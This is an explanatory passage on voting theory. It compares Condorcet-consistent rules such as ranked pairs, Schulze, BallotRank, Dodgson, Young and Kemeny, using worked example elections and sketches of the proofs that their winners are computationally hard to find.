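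Every Schulze winner is also a Split Cycle winner. A Schulze winner X has a path to each rival Y that is at least as strong as Y's strongest path to X, and so at least as strong as any direct victory of Y over X. Some Split Cycle winners are not Schulze winners, because Split Cycle compares X's path to Y only with Y's direct victory over X. Split Cycle often leaves more candidates tied than Schulze does. Stable Voting, a later rule by Holliday and Pacuit that chooses among the Split Cycle winners, is much harder to compute.

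Dickey and colleagues point out that maximin, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle depend only on the order of the margins. Ranked pairs also depends only on this order. Under all four rules, doubling a margin does not change the winners unless it overtakes another margin.

### Ranked pairs

Tideman proposed ranked pairs in 1987 to stop clones from affecting the result. The rule sorts the pairwise victories from largest to smallest margin and locks in each one in turn, unless it would form a cycle with those already locked. The locked victories then rank all the candidates, and the first one wins. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because none of its victories can be part of a cycle.

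In the test election, D's victory over A comes first, with a margin of 5. Four victories follow with a margin of 3, and the result depends on their order:

- If A's victories over B and C come before C's victory over D, the rule locks them and has to reject C over D, which would form a cycle. The final order is D, A, B, C.
- If C over D comes first and A over B second, the rule rejects A over C and B over C. The order is C, D, A, B.
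- If C over D comes first and B over C second, the rule rejects A over B. The order is B, C, D, A.

There are 24 ways to order the four victories. D wins in 14 of them, and B and C win in 5 each.

Breaking ties by a fixed list, such as alphabetical order, gives a single winner. With m candidates, there are then at most m(m − 1)/2 victories to check, with a simple search for a cycle each time. But the list favours some candidates over others before anybody has voted. Tideman's original version of ranked pairs avoids this by naming as winners all candidates who win under at least one order of the equal margins.

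Ranked pairs treats candidates equally if it elects everyone who wins under some order of the equal margins, but this fairness makes the full set of winners hard to compute. Trying every order soon becomes impossible, since 20 equal margins have about 2.4 quintillion orders. Brill and Fischer proved in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* that deciding whether a particular candidate wins under some order is NP-complete. Finding one winner is still easy, because any order produces one.

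The problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed ranking, pair by pair. Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that a ranking comes from some order of the equal margins exactly when it meets the following condition. Whenever X is ranked above Y although Y beats X, there must be a path from X to Y that only runs down the ranking, and each margin along it must be at least as large as Y's margin over X. In the order D, A, B, C, for example, C beats D by 3, and the path from D through A to C meets the condition.

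To prove hardness, Brill and Fischer translate a logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x is true or y is false", is satisfied. This is the NP-complete problem that SAT solvers work on. The election has a target candidate T, one candidate for each clause, and four for each variable x: the statements "x" and "not x", and a gate for each statement.

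Each clause beats T by 2, so T needs a path of strength 2 to every clause. T beats every gate by 2, each gate beats its statement by 2, and each statement beats the clauses it satisfies by 2. The only useful path from T to a clause therefore goes through a gate and then a statement that satisfies the clause.

In addition, "x" beats the gate of "not x" by 4, and "not x" beats the gate of "x" by 4. Ranked pairs locks these larger victories first. Locking both gates' victories over their own statements would then complete a cycle, so the rule can lock only one of them. The order of the equal margins determines which one it locks, and therefore whether x is true or false. T can thus reach every clause, and win, exactly when some choice of values satisfies the whole puzzle.

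Every step of this argument relies on equal margins. If all the margins differ, there is only one order and the winner is quick to compute. Equal margins are rare in a public election with tens of thousands of voters and a handful of candidates, but they can be unavoidable in a small poll. When 33 voters rank nine options, there are 36 margins but only 17 possible sizes, the odd numbers from 1 to 33. *It Only Takes a Few* (Brandt, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2013) showed that the problem remains hard even for a small constant number of voters.

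A small change to ranked pairs removes the difficulty. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) proposes a variant that also rejects a victory if its loser already has a locked defeat. Each candidate then has at most one locked defeat, and the locked victories form a tree with the winner at its root. In the test election, River elects B, C or D, as ranked pairs does. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding everyone who wins under some order. If a candidate is certain to have a locked defeat with a margin of 10, no smaller defeat can be locked against them in any order, so the algorithm can follow all the orders in one pass.

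Ranked pairs also leads to hard problems when the nominees are not yet known. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* studies whether a party's nominee will win regardless of whom the other parties nominate. Under Copeland's rule, one can check this in polynomial time by testing each possible rival separately and choosing the nominee from every remaining party that is worst for the original nominee. This works because each added nominee changes the two scores independently. The problem also takes polynomial time under maximin. Under ranked pairs it is coNP-complete, even with 12 voters and at most two potential nominees per party, because a new candidate's victories can change which of the others' victories the rule locks.

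### Black's rule

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the Borda winner. Of these rules, it needs the least computation starting from the ballots, because computing the Borda points takes only one pass through them and checking for a Condorcet winner does not require the full table of margins.

In the test election, the rule falls back on the Borda scores, which tie A, B and D. Unlike maximin and the path-based rules, it excludes C. The rule's two parts use different standards for a good winner, and a single ballot that creates or breaks a cycle can switch the election from one to the other.

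### BallotRank

BallotRank, which Todd and Volić proposed in January 2026, adapts PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. It models a walker who moves from each candidate to one who beat that candidate. Larger defeats make a move more likely. The walker also has a small chance of staying put, which grows with the current candidate's share of all winning margins. The candidate with whom the walker spends the most time wins.

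In the test election, A loses only to D, by 5, and has 6 of the 18 points of winning margin, a share of 1/3. The walker therefore moves from A to D with probability 5/(5 + 1/3), or 15/16, and otherwise stays at A. Solving the equations for all four candidates shows that the walker spends 29.9% of its time at D, 29.8% at A, 21.5% at C and 18.8% at B.

The result depends on a setting called the damping parameter. At its usual value of 0.85, the walker ignores the arrows in 15% of moves and jumps to a random candidate. A now comes first with 29.8%, ahead of D with 29.1%. BallotRank is Condorcet-consistent when the parameter is 1, because there are no random jumps and a walker who reaches a Condorcet winner never leaves. Smaller values don't guarantee this, but Todd and Volić found that BallotRank picked the Condorcet winner in all 18,345 of their real elections and online polls that had one,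 for each of four values from 0.5 to 1.

Todd and Volić also compared the rules on the 16 public elections in their collections that have no Condorcet winner. Maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule agreed in 14 of them, and maximin gave a tie in the other two. BallotRank chose the same winner as the other three rules in only six of the 14. They consider this difference an advantage, since BallotRank uses more of the information in the margins.

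At least two of the eight disagreements have a simpler explanation, which is that a victory can be measured in more than one way when voters leave candidates off their ballots. One can use the margin or the number of votes for the winning side, which Schulze calls "winning votes". Schulze shows that the two measures put victories in the same order if every voter ranks all the candidates, but most real ballots are incomplete.

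In the Minneapolis cycle of 2021, Worlobah's win over Arab has the smallest margin, 19 votes, so maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all elect Arab if they use margins. Gordon's win over Worlobah has the fewest winning votes, 3,708, so all three rules elect Worlobah if they use winning votes. Todd and Volić report that Worlobah wins under these three rules and Arab wins under BallotRank, which uses margins.

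The same thing happened in an Aberdeenshire ward in 2022. Grant's only defeat was by 9 votes and Payne's was by 70, yet Todd and Volić list Payne as the winner under the three older rules. If defeats were measured by margin, all three would have elected Grant, as BallotRank does when its parameter is close to 1.

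## How does Dodgson's rule choose, and why is its winner hard to find?

Most of the quick rules use only the pairwise margins, but Dodgson's rule also depends on where the candidates are ranked on each ballot. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps that would make that candidate the Condorcet winner, where each swap exchanges two neighbouring names on one voter's ballot. The candidate with the lowest score wins.

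In the eleven-voter test election, a candidate needs 6 votes to win a pairwise contest.

| Candidate | Loses to | Votes needed | Cheapest way to get them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D (3–8) | 3 against D | Pass D on three D>A>B>C ballots | 3 |
| B | A (4–7) | 2 against A | Pass A on two A>B>C>D ballots | 2 |
| C | A (4–7), B (4–7) | 2 against each | Pass B and then A on two A>B>C>D ballots | 4 |
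| D | B (5–6), C (4–7) | 1 against B, 2 against C | Pass C on the C>D>B>A ballot, then C and B on one A>B>C>D ballot | 3 |

B wins with a score of 2. Each swap gives a candidate one more vote against one rival, so a candidate's score is at least the total number of extra votes they need. All four candidates' scores equal that minimum here, because the rivals they have to overtake are ranked directly above them on enough ballots.

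### What Dodgson proposed in 1876

Dodgson published the pamphlet *A Method of Taking Votes on More than Two Issues* in March 1876. According to Mclean's *Voting* (2019), it proposes that a meeting elect anyone with more than half of the first places, and otherwise look for a Condorcet winner. If there is none, the candidates outside the top cycle drop out, and the chairman announces how many vote changes each remaining candidate would need to beat all its rivals. The meeting then votes again, and elects nobody if the cycle persists.

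Dodgson therefore meant the count as information for a second vote, and other people turned it into a rule for choosing the winner. Brandt reports in *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule* that the economist Peter Fishburn named the rule after Dodgson in 1977 while admitting that this might be unfair. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, however, treat it as Dodgson's own definition in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*. In one of the pamphlet's examples, with eleven voters and four candidates, the rule would not have produced a single winner, because two candidates tie with a score of 1.

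### Why some votes cost more than others

In other elections, a candidate has to pass rivals it already beats to reach one it needs to overtake. Brandt gives an example by Fishburn with 43 voters, where a candidate needs 22 votes to win a contest.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 15 | C>A>D>B |
| 9 | B>D>C>A |
| 9 | A>B>D>C |
| 5 | A>C>B>D |
| 5 | B>A>C>D |

A loses only to C, by 19 to 24, and needs 3 more votes. C is directly above A on the first fifteen ballots, so A's score is 3. C loses only to B, by 20 to 23, and needs 2 more votes. But on every ballot where B is above C, either A or D is between them, so C must pass one of them to reach B. That swap gains nothing, because C already beats both A and D. Each vote C gains against B therefore takes two swaps, and C's score is 4. B needs at least 8 swaps and D at least 13, so A wins, although C needs fewer votes than A.

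Finding a score is therefore a covering problem. Moving a candidate up j places on a ballot costs j swaps and gains one vote against each of the j candidates it passes. The task is to choose a move for every ballot so that the candidate gets all the votes it needs at the lowest total cost. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, wrote this as an integer programme, which asks for whole numbers that minimise a sum under certain linear conditions. Let Nᵢ be the number of ballots of type i, meaning ballots with the same ranking, and let xᵢⱼ be the number of these on which the candidate moves up j places. The programme minimises the sum of all the terms j·xᵢⱼ under two conditions:

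- For each type i, the numbers xᵢ₀, xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on add up to Nᵢ.
- For each rival Y, the xᵢⱼ for all moves that take the candidate past Y add up to at least the number of votes it needs against Y.

This is hard because the numbers must be whole. If one could swap names on a fraction of a ballot, a standard method would take only polynomial time to find the solution with the fewest swaps.

### The proof that scores are hard to compute

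Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that deciding whether a candidate's Dodgson score is at most k is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check whether a given list of at most k swaps makes the candidate the Condorcet winner. *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 1997) gave a different hardness proof that reveals more about the score.

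Their reduction starts from three-dimensional matching, an NP-complete problem. Suppose an airline has q pilots, q navigators and q engineers, and a list of t possible crews, each with one person from each profession. The problem is to decide whether q crews can be picked from the list so that everybody flies exactly once.

The election has a target candidate T, a candidate for each of the 3q people, and two blockers, R and S. There are 2t − 1 voters:

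- Each crew on the list gives one ballot. From the bottom up, it ranks a blocker, T, the crew's pilot, navigator and engineer, the other blocker, and then everybody else. The blockers exchange places from one crew ballot to the next.
- The other t − 1 voters rank T first.

T beats both blockers but loses to each of the 3q people by one vote, t − 1 to t. It needs one more vote against each of them, so its score is at least 3q.

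For example, with two people in each profession and the crews P1-N1-E1 and P2-N2-E2, the crew ballots are P2>N2>E2>S>E1>N1>P1>T>R and P1>N1>E1>R>E2>N2>P2>T>S. A third voter ranks T first. Moving T up three places on each crew ballot uses six swaps and takes it past each of the six people once.

In general, if a valid choice of crews exists, moving T up three places on each of their ballots takes exactly 3q swaps. Conversely, a score of 3q implies that such a choice exists. T has 3q votes to gain, so each of the 3q swaps must gain one, and T cannot pass a blocker or pass anybody twice. T has to pass each of the q engineers, and on a crew ballot it reaches the engineer only after passing the navigator and the pilot. T therefore moves up three places on exactly q ballots, and the crews on those ballots include everybody exactly once.

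If there is no valid choice, the score is 3q + 1, because T can always move to the top of a single crew ballot, past all 3q people and one blocker. If the second crew in the example were P1-N2-E2, no crew would include P2, and T's score would be 7. The score is therefore always either 3q or 3q + 1, and finding out which one solves the crew problem.

### Why finding the winner is harder still

A short list of swaps can show that a candidate's score is low, but not that every rival's score is at least as high. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that the winner problem for Dodgson's rule is complete for the complexity class Theta-2-p (parallel access to NP).

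The problem belongs to this class because an algorithm can submit queries about every candidate's possible scores at once and then compare the results. No score exceeds n(m − 1), since that many swaps are always enough to move a candidate to the top of every ballot. In the test election, this bound is 33 for each of the four candidates, which gives 4 × 33 = 132 queries.

The proof that the problem is as hard as anything in Theta-2-p uses a test by the complexity theorist Klaus Wagner. The test uses lists of an even number of questions from an NP-complete problem, with all the questions whose answer is yes placed first. A problem is Theta-2-p-hard if a reduction can turn any such list into a single question of that problem, whose answer is yes exactly when the list has an odd number of yeses.

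Wagner's test works because the outcome of any algorithm in the class can be written as such a list. Suppose the algorithm asks N questions at once. For each j from 1 to N, the list includes the statement that at least j of the answers are yes. For each j from 0 to N, it also includes the statement that either more than j are yes, or some j of them are and the algorithm would accept if all the others were no. Each statement has short evidence when true, so each is an NP question. If exactly c answers are yes, then 2c of the statements are always true and one more is true exactly when the algorithm accepts, so the number of true statements is odd exactly when it accepts.

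Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn each question on Wagner's list into a crew problem and then into an election. The target's score in each election is a known number K if the answer to the question is yes and K + 1 if it is no. Suppose there are four questions and K is 6 for each.

| Answers | Scores | Sum of 1st and 3rd | Sum of 2nd and 4th |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 6, 6, 7, 7 | 13 | 13 |
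| yes, yes, yes, no | 6, 6, 6, 7 | 12 | 13 |

Since the yeses come first, the two answers differ in exactly one pair if the number of yeses is odd, and in no pair otherwise. The first sum is therefore lower exactly when the number of yeses is odd. If K varies between elections, the sums shift by known amounts, which can be corrected by adding an election with a known score. For example, a single ballot that ranks the target last of r + 1 candidates gives a score of r.

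To use the sums, the proof needs a single election in which one candidate's score equals the total of the scores from several elections. The construction makes these elections share a target candidate, T, but no other candidates. Each original ballot becomes the top of a new ballot, with the other elections' candidates ranked below. Voters from each election then rank T above every candidate from the others, which gives T too much support. The construction adds voters to cancel this advantage.

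Suppose we combine two elections that have three voters each and share a candidate T, then add five more voters. The second election's three voters all rank T above the first election's candidates. Four of the five added voters rank those candidates above T and one ranks them below, so the eight votes from outside the first election split 4 to 4. The added ballots also place a long row of dummy candidates directly above T, so T would need too many swaps there to pass any of the original candidates. The smallest set of swaps that makes T win is therefore the same as in the original elections, and T's score in the combined election is the sum of its two original scores.

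The last step puts the two totals into one election, so that their targets compete for the same office. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006), in *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, illustrate it with two tiny elections. In one, the ballots are P>Q>R, R>P>Q and Q>R>P, and P has a score of 1 because it loses only to R, by 1 to 2. The other has the single ballot Z>Y>X, which gives X a score of 2. The merged election has eight voters:

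| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | P>Q>R>Y>Z>X |
| 1 | R>P>Q>Y>Z>X |
| 1 | Q>R>P>Y>Z>X |
| 1 | Z>Y>X>R>Q>P |
| 1 | X>Y>Z>R>Q>P |
| 2 | X>P>Y>Z>R>Q |
| 1 | P>X>Y>Z>R>Q |

P and X tie 4 to 4, so each needs one more vote against the other. P also needs one against R, as before, and X needs one each against Y and Z. Their scores are 2 and 3, each one more than in the separate elections, and every other candidate's score is higher. P therefore wins exactly when its score in the separate elections was no higher than X's. In larger elections, rows of dummy candidates again keep the two parts from interfering. Together, these steps turn the question about the number of yeses into whether one candidate wins a Dodgson election.

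Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had left open whether the winner problem was in NP. The 1997 proof implies that it is not, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it never stops growing. If a Theta-2-p-complete problem were in NP, every other problem in Theta-2-p would be too, including those in coNP, and the hierarchy would collapse to NP. So even after a computer has found the Dodgson winner, there is probably no short proof, in general, that the result is correct.

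Caragiannis and colleagues report that the problem is still Theta-2-p-complete if a candidate only has to become a weak Condorcet winner, or if the question is whether a candidate is the only winner. But if either the number of candidates or the number of voters stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and algorithms for real elections take advantage of this.

### Young's rule

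H. Peyton Young proposed a rule in 1977 that removes voters instead of changing their ballots. A candidate's score is the smallest number of voters whose removal would make that candidate the Condorcet winner, and the lowest score wins. In the test election, the rule has a different result from Dodgson's:

- C loses to both A and B by 3. Removing the four D>A>B>C voters turns both defeats into victories by one vote, so C's score is 4.
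- D loses to C by 3 and to B by 1. Removing the three A>B>C>D voters and one C>B>D>A voter is enough, so D's score is also 4.
- A loses to D by 5. Six voters who prefer D have to go, for example all four who rank C first and two who rank D first.
- B cannot become the Condorcet winner, however many voters leave. More than half of the remaining voters would have to prefer B to A, and more than half would have to prefer B to C. At least one voter would then rank B above both, and no ballot does.

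If Young's rule requires a strict Condorcet winner, C and D tie, and Dodgson's winner, B, is the only candidate with no chance. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that Young's original rule required only a weak Condorcet winner, in which case B, C and D tie with a score of 3, as they do under maximin.

A method that replaces voters instead of removing them can make any candidate win. Some authors had equated this method with Young's rule, but *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) showed that it is a different rule whose winners are also hard to compute.

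Removing a voter can help a candidate against one rival and hurt it against another. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with two A>B>C>D ballots and one each of A>B>D>C, C>A>D>B, D>B>A>C and D>B>C>A. B loses to A by 4 to 2, so two voters who prefer A to B must be removed for B to tie with A. Removing the two A>B>C>D voters achieves this, but B then loses to D by 3 to 1. If one of them and the C>A>D>B voter are removed instead, B ties with both A and D and beats C.

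Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2003), in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*, proved that the winner problem for the strict version of Young's rule is Theta-2-p-complete. The proof uses set packing, which can be described as finding the largest number p of committees on a list that can meet at the same time if nobody can attend two meetings.

The candidates are a target T, a rival U and every person who sits on a committee. For each committee, one voter ranks its members first, then U, then T, and then the remaining people. Two voters rank T first, then all the people, then U. The other voters, one fewer than the number of committees, rank all the people first, then T, then U.

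T needs a majority over U among the voters who stay. All the committee voters prefer U, so they have to be in the minority. To keep as many voters as possible, one would keep p committee voters and p + 1 others, including the two who rank T first. If a person is on just one of the p committees, then p voters prefer that person to T and p + 1 prefer T. If the person is on two of them, the totals are reversed and T loses. The remaining committees therefore cannot overlap, and the largest electorate in which T is the Condorcet winner has 2p + 1 voters.

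Rothe and colleagues then put two lists of committees into the same election, each with its own target. The target whose list allows more simultaneous meetings needs fewer removals, and deciding which list allows more, or whether they tie, is Theta-2-p-complete. They also replace every other candidate with a large group of near-copies, which the voters rank in rotating orders. None of these copies can be the Condorcet winner with more than one voter left, so one of the targets must win. Finding the winner under the original version of Young's rule is also Theta-2-p-complete, according to Caragiannis and colleagues.

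### Copying every ballot can change the winner

Dodgson's rule also has serious defects unrelated to computation. Brandt collected four, each with an example. One is that the winner can change when every voter is replaced by the same number of identical copies. Brandt's example has 12 voters, so a candidate needs 7 votes to win a pairwise contest.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | D>C>A>B |
| 2 | B>C>A>D |
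| 2 | C>A>B>D |
| 2 | D>B>C>A |
| 2 | A>B>C>D |
| 1 | A>D>B>C |
| 1 | D>A>B>C |

A loses only to C, by 4 to 8, and needs 3 swaps. D loses to A by 5 to 7 and ties with both B and C, so it needs two more votes against A and one more against each of B and C, which takes 4 swaps. B and C also need at least 4 swaps each, so A wins.

With three copies of every ballot, there are 36 voters and 19 votes win a contest. A now needs 7 more votes against C. D needs 4 more against A but still only one each against B and C, because those contests are still tied. D therefore wins with a score of 6 to A's 7. For q copies, A's score is 2q + 1 and D's is q + 3, so A wins with one copy, they tie with two copies, and D wins with three or more.

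Young's rule has the same defect, which Young called an "absurdity" when discussing majority voting. Fishburn proposed a version of Dodgson's rule without it, which divides each candidate's score by the number of copies and takes the limit as that number grows. In the example, the limit is 2 for A and 1 for D. This version is equivalent to allowing swaps on fractions of a ballot, which removes the whole-number requirement from the integer programme. Rothe and colleagues proved that its winners can be found in polynomial time. McCabe-Dansted (2010), in *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity*, argues that Fishburn's version is truer to Dodgson's idea than the usual rule.

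The size of the electorate matters mainly in small or very close elections. McCabe-Dansted proved that for a given number of candidates, the Dodgson score and its fractional version differ by less than a fixed amount, however many people vote.

### Moving a candidate up can make it lose

Another defect of Dodgson's rule is that a candidate can lose because voters ranked it higher. In the 43-voter election, A wins with a score of 3 because C needs two swaps to gain each vote against B. Suppose two of the five voters with B>A>C>D move A to first place, making their ballots A>B>C>D. C is now directly below B on these two ballots, so it can gain the two votes it needs against B with one swap each. A still needs 3 votes against C, because those two voters already preferred A to C. C therefore wins with a score of 2.

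A voting rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on some ballots, with nothing else changed, never makes that candidate lose. Fishburn proved that Dodgson's rule is monotonic with up to three candidates, so it can fail only with four or more. It can still fail when swaps are allowed on fractions of ballots. With exact fractions, A's score in the 43-voter election is 2.5 and C's is 3, but if all five B>A>C>D voters rank A first, C's score falls to 1.5.

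In Brandt's third example, which comes from the political scientist Hannu Nurmi, Dodgson's rule elects a candidate who loses every pairwise contest. Of 29 voters, 10 rank D>A>B>C, 8 rank B>C>A>D, 7 rank C>A>B>D and 4 rank D>C>A>B. D loses to each rival by 14 to 15, and 15 voters rank D last. D still wins because three swaps on a single B>C>A>D ballot would make D the Condorcet winner, whereas C needs 4 swaps, A at least 5 and B at least 7. If all the ballots are reversed, D beats each rival 15 to 14 and wins again. Maximin has the same weakness.

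Adding a similar candidate can also change the winner. Suppose 5 voters rank A>B>C, 4 rank B>C>A and 3 rank C>A>B. A needs two more votes to beat C, which takes 2 swaps, while B needs 3 swaps and C needs 4, so A wins. If a near-copy of C then enters right below C on every ballot, A has to overtake both, which takes 4 swaps. B's score is still 3, so B wins. Allowing fractional swaps does not fix this problem or the previous one.

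Fishburn compared several Condorcet-consistent rules in 1977 and considered Dodgson's the least attractive, partly because its winner is sometimes very difficult to compute. Schulze's rule has none of the four defects and is quick to compute.

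## How does Kemeny's rule choose, and why is its ranking hard to find?

Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking of all the candidates that is closest to the ballots, whereas Dodgson's rule changes the ballots until some candidate beats everybody else. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959 for a group of experts who need a common ranking.

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite order. For example, A>B>C and B>C>A disagree about A and B and about A and C, so their distance is 2. The Kemeny ranking is the one with the smallest sum of distances to all the ballots, and its top candidate wins. If several rankings tie, each of their top candidates is a winner.

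In the eleven-voter test election, D>A>B>C has a distance of 3 to each of the three A>B>C>D ballots, 0 to the four D>A>B>C ballots, 5 to the three C>B>D>A ballots and 4 to the C>D>B>A ballot. The total is 9 + 0 + 15 + 4 = 28. One could work out the totals for all 24 rankings this way, but 15 candidates have 1.3 trillion possible rankings.

Kemeny left open whether to add up the distances or their squares. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, gave a good reason to prefer plain distances. In the earlier election with 3 ballots of A>B>C and 2 of B>C>A, A is the Condorcet winner, although the Borda count elects B. A>B>C has the smallest total distance, 4, against 5 for B>A>C. But the sum of squares is 8 for A>B>C and only 5 for B>A>C, so squaring elects B, as the Borda count does.

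### From distances to overridden majorities

A second way of writing the total makes the rule much easier to apply by hand. Take a pair of candidates that splits the voters a to b, with a the larger number. A ranking that sides with the majority on this pair disagrees with b ballots. A ranking that sides with the minority disagrees with a ballots, which is b plus the margin, a − b. Every ranking therefore pays b for the pair, and a ranking that overrides the majority pays the margin on top. Summing over all pairs gives

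total distance = (sum of the minority votes over all pairs) + (sum of the margins the ranking overrides).

The first sum is the same for every ranking, so the Kemeny ranking is the one that overrides the smallest total margin. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) both start from this identity.

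In the test election, the minority has 4 votes on four of the pairs, 3 on A versus D, and 5 on B versus D, so the constant is 24. The table shows the best ranking for each possible winner.

| First place | Best ranking | Majorities it overrides | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D>A>B>C | B over D (1), C over D (3) | 24 + 4 = 28 |
| A | A>B>C>D | D over A (5) | 24 + 5 = 29 |
| B | B>D>A>C | A over B (3), C over D (3) | 24 + 6 = 30 |
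| C | C>D>A>B | A over C (3), B over C (3), B over D (1) | 24 + 7 = 31 |

(The ranking B>C>D>A does equally well for B.) In this election, Kemeny's rule elects D, Copeland's rule ties A and B, and Dodgson's rule elects B.

Under Kemeny's rule, D>A>B>C beats A>B>C>D, even though A>B>C>D fits five majorities and overrides only one. That one is a majority of 5, while the two that D>A>B>C overrides add up to 4. Slater's rule, which Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra call Kemeny's "qualitative variant" in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, counts overridden majorities without weighing them by size, so it elects A.

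In a Kemeny ranking, no candidate beats the one directly above. If one did, swapping the two would change the order of only that pair and lower the total disagreement with the voters by the margin of the win. A Condorcet winner therefore always comes first, and a candidate who loses every contest always comes last. Members of the top cycle come before everyone else, because each of them beats every outsider and any other order would put an outsider directly above a member somewhere.

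Kemeny's rule avoids three of the four defects that Brandt found in Dodgson's rule. It never elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Copying every ballot the same number of times multiplies each ranking's total disagreements with the ballots by the same number, so the winner stays the same. If a voter moves the winner up past one rival, the total falls by 1 for every ranking with the winner on top and by no more than 1 for any other ranking, so the winner still wins.

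Similar candidates can still change the result. In the earlier election where 5 voters rank A>B>C, 4 rank B>C>A and 3 rank C>A>B, Kemeny's rule elects A by overriding C's majority of 2 over A. If two near-copies of C enter right below C on every ballot, a ranking with A first must override three majorities of 2, for a total of 6. A ranking with B first and A last overrides only A's majority of 4 over B, so B wins.

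### The only rule that agrees with its own districts

The best-known argument for Kemeny's rule is a theorem of Young and Levenglick. They consider rules that take a profile and return a ranking of the candidates, or several rankings in case of a tie, and impose three conditions:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike. If two candidates trade names on every ballot, they trade places in the result.
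- Reinforcement: if two separate electorates have chosen rankings in common, the combined electorate chooses exactly those common rankings.
- The Condorcet condition: if X beats Y, no chosen ranking puts Y directly above X. If X and Y tie and are neighbours in a chosen ranking, swapping them gives another chosen ranking.

Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet condition. The Condorcet condition is stronger than requiring a Condorcet winner to come first, because it applies to every pair of neighbours in the ranking.

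Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement because a ranking's total distance from the votes in two districts is the sum of its totals in each. A ranking with the smallest total in each district therefore has the smallest total in both combined, and any ranking that ties with it overall must also tie with it in each district.

This does not contradict the earlier result that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies reinforcement for winners. In the nine-voter example, the northern district has two copies of Condorcet's cycle, so A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B tie there under Kemeny's rule. The southern district's ranking is A>C>B. A is therefore a winner in both districts, tied with B and C in the north. But the districts have no whole ranking in common, so reinforcement for rankings does not constrain the combined result. The combined ranking is C>A>B, so A no longer wins.

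The first step of the uniqueness proof shows that a rule satisfying the conditions can depend only on the margins. Suppose two electorates have the same margins and a third has the opposite ones. Combining the third with either of the others makes every pair tie, and the Condorcet condition then allows every ranking. By reinforcement, adding an electorate that allows every ranking changes nothing. The three electorates together must therefore choose the same rankings as the first alone and as the second alone, so the first two choose the same rankings.

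The rest of the proof treats each set of margins as a point in space. Reinforcement implies that the points where a given ranking wins form a region without dents or holes, and the other conditions force the boundaries between regions to lie where Kemeny's rule puts them. Young and Levenglick also weakened the Condorcet condition so that it only concerns a candidate who ties with everyone. Moving that candidate up or down a winning ranking must produce another winning ranking. Only two more rules satisfy the weaker conditions, one that reverses Kemeny's rankings and one that always declares all rankings tied.

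How much the theorem matters depends on what the voters are choosing. A committee that must agree on a full order of priorities has good reason to want reinforcement for rankings. If only the top candidate takes office, C can win overall even though two districts each elect A, as in the example.

### Voting as a search for the truth

Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* distinguishes two views of why voters disagree. On the first, voters have different values, and a voting rule should find a fair compromise, which it can naturally do by minimising the total disagreement. On the second, held by the eighteenth-century founders of voting theory, there is a correct order, and voters disagree because some of them misjudge it. The rule should find the order most likely to be correct. Young shows that the two views can lead to the same method, which Condorcet had proposed in a rudimentary form.

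For the second view, suppose that each voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and independently of all other judgments. The test election contains 11 × 6 = 66 judgments. If the true order is D>A>B>C, 38 of them are right and 28 are wrong, which has probability p³⁸(1 − p)²⁸. If the true order is A>B>C>D, 37 are right and 29 are wrong, which has probability p³⁷(1 − p)²⁹. The first probability is larger by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 if p is 0.6. Each additional disagreement divides the probability by this factor, so the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total distance.

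(Independent judgments could make a single voter's preferences cyclic, which a ballot cannot express. Leaving out such cases changes the probability by the same factor for every true order, so it does not affect the comparison.)

This argument also supports the ranking more strongly than the winner. In the election with 3 ballots of A>B>C and 2 of B>C>A, suppose that voters are right only 55% of the time and that all six orders were equally likely beforehand. The most likely order is A>B>C. But the chance that a candidate is truly the best is the sum of the chances of all the orders with that candidate on top, which is about 44% for B and 40% for A. If voters are right 60% of the time, A is slightly ahead. Someone who needs only the best candidate and thinks voters are barely better than chance should therefore elect B here rather than A, the Kemeny winner.

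The assumptions are also demanding. Voters who read the same newspapers don't make independent mistakes, and candidates close in merit are surely harder to compare than candidates far apart.

### Breaking cycles at the lowest cost

If the majority graph has no cycles, the Kemeny ranking is easy to find, because some ranking agrees with every majority. Otherwise, one has to choose which arrows to override. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose reversal leaves a directed graph without cycles. The arrows that a ranking overrides form such a set, since reversing them makes every arrow point down the ranking. Conversely, reversing any feedback arc set leaves a graph whose arrows all point down some ranking. Finding the Kemeny ranking is therefore the same problem as finding the feedback arc set with the smallest total margin.

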